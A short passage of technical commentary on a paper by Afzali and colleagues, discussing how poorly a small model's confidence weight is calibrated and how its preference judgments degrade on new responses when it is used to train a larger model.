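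The paper calls this weight well calibrated because it lies between 0 and 1, but that range doesn't make it match any agreement rate. In one example where the small model disagreed with the human label, the weight was 0.9999. The method needs confidence to rank comparisons roughly correctly, but a developer who wanted to use $p$ as a soft label would first have to recalibrate it against human votes.

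The small model's confidence also became unreliable on new kinds of responses. When the larger model generated fresh responses during training and the small model judged them, the score on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data was 55%, compared with 85% for a purpose-built reward model. Afzali and colleagues think this happened because the new responses were unlike those the small model had learned from, and they suggest updating the small model as the larger one changes. These updates would require collecting new human votes throughout training.
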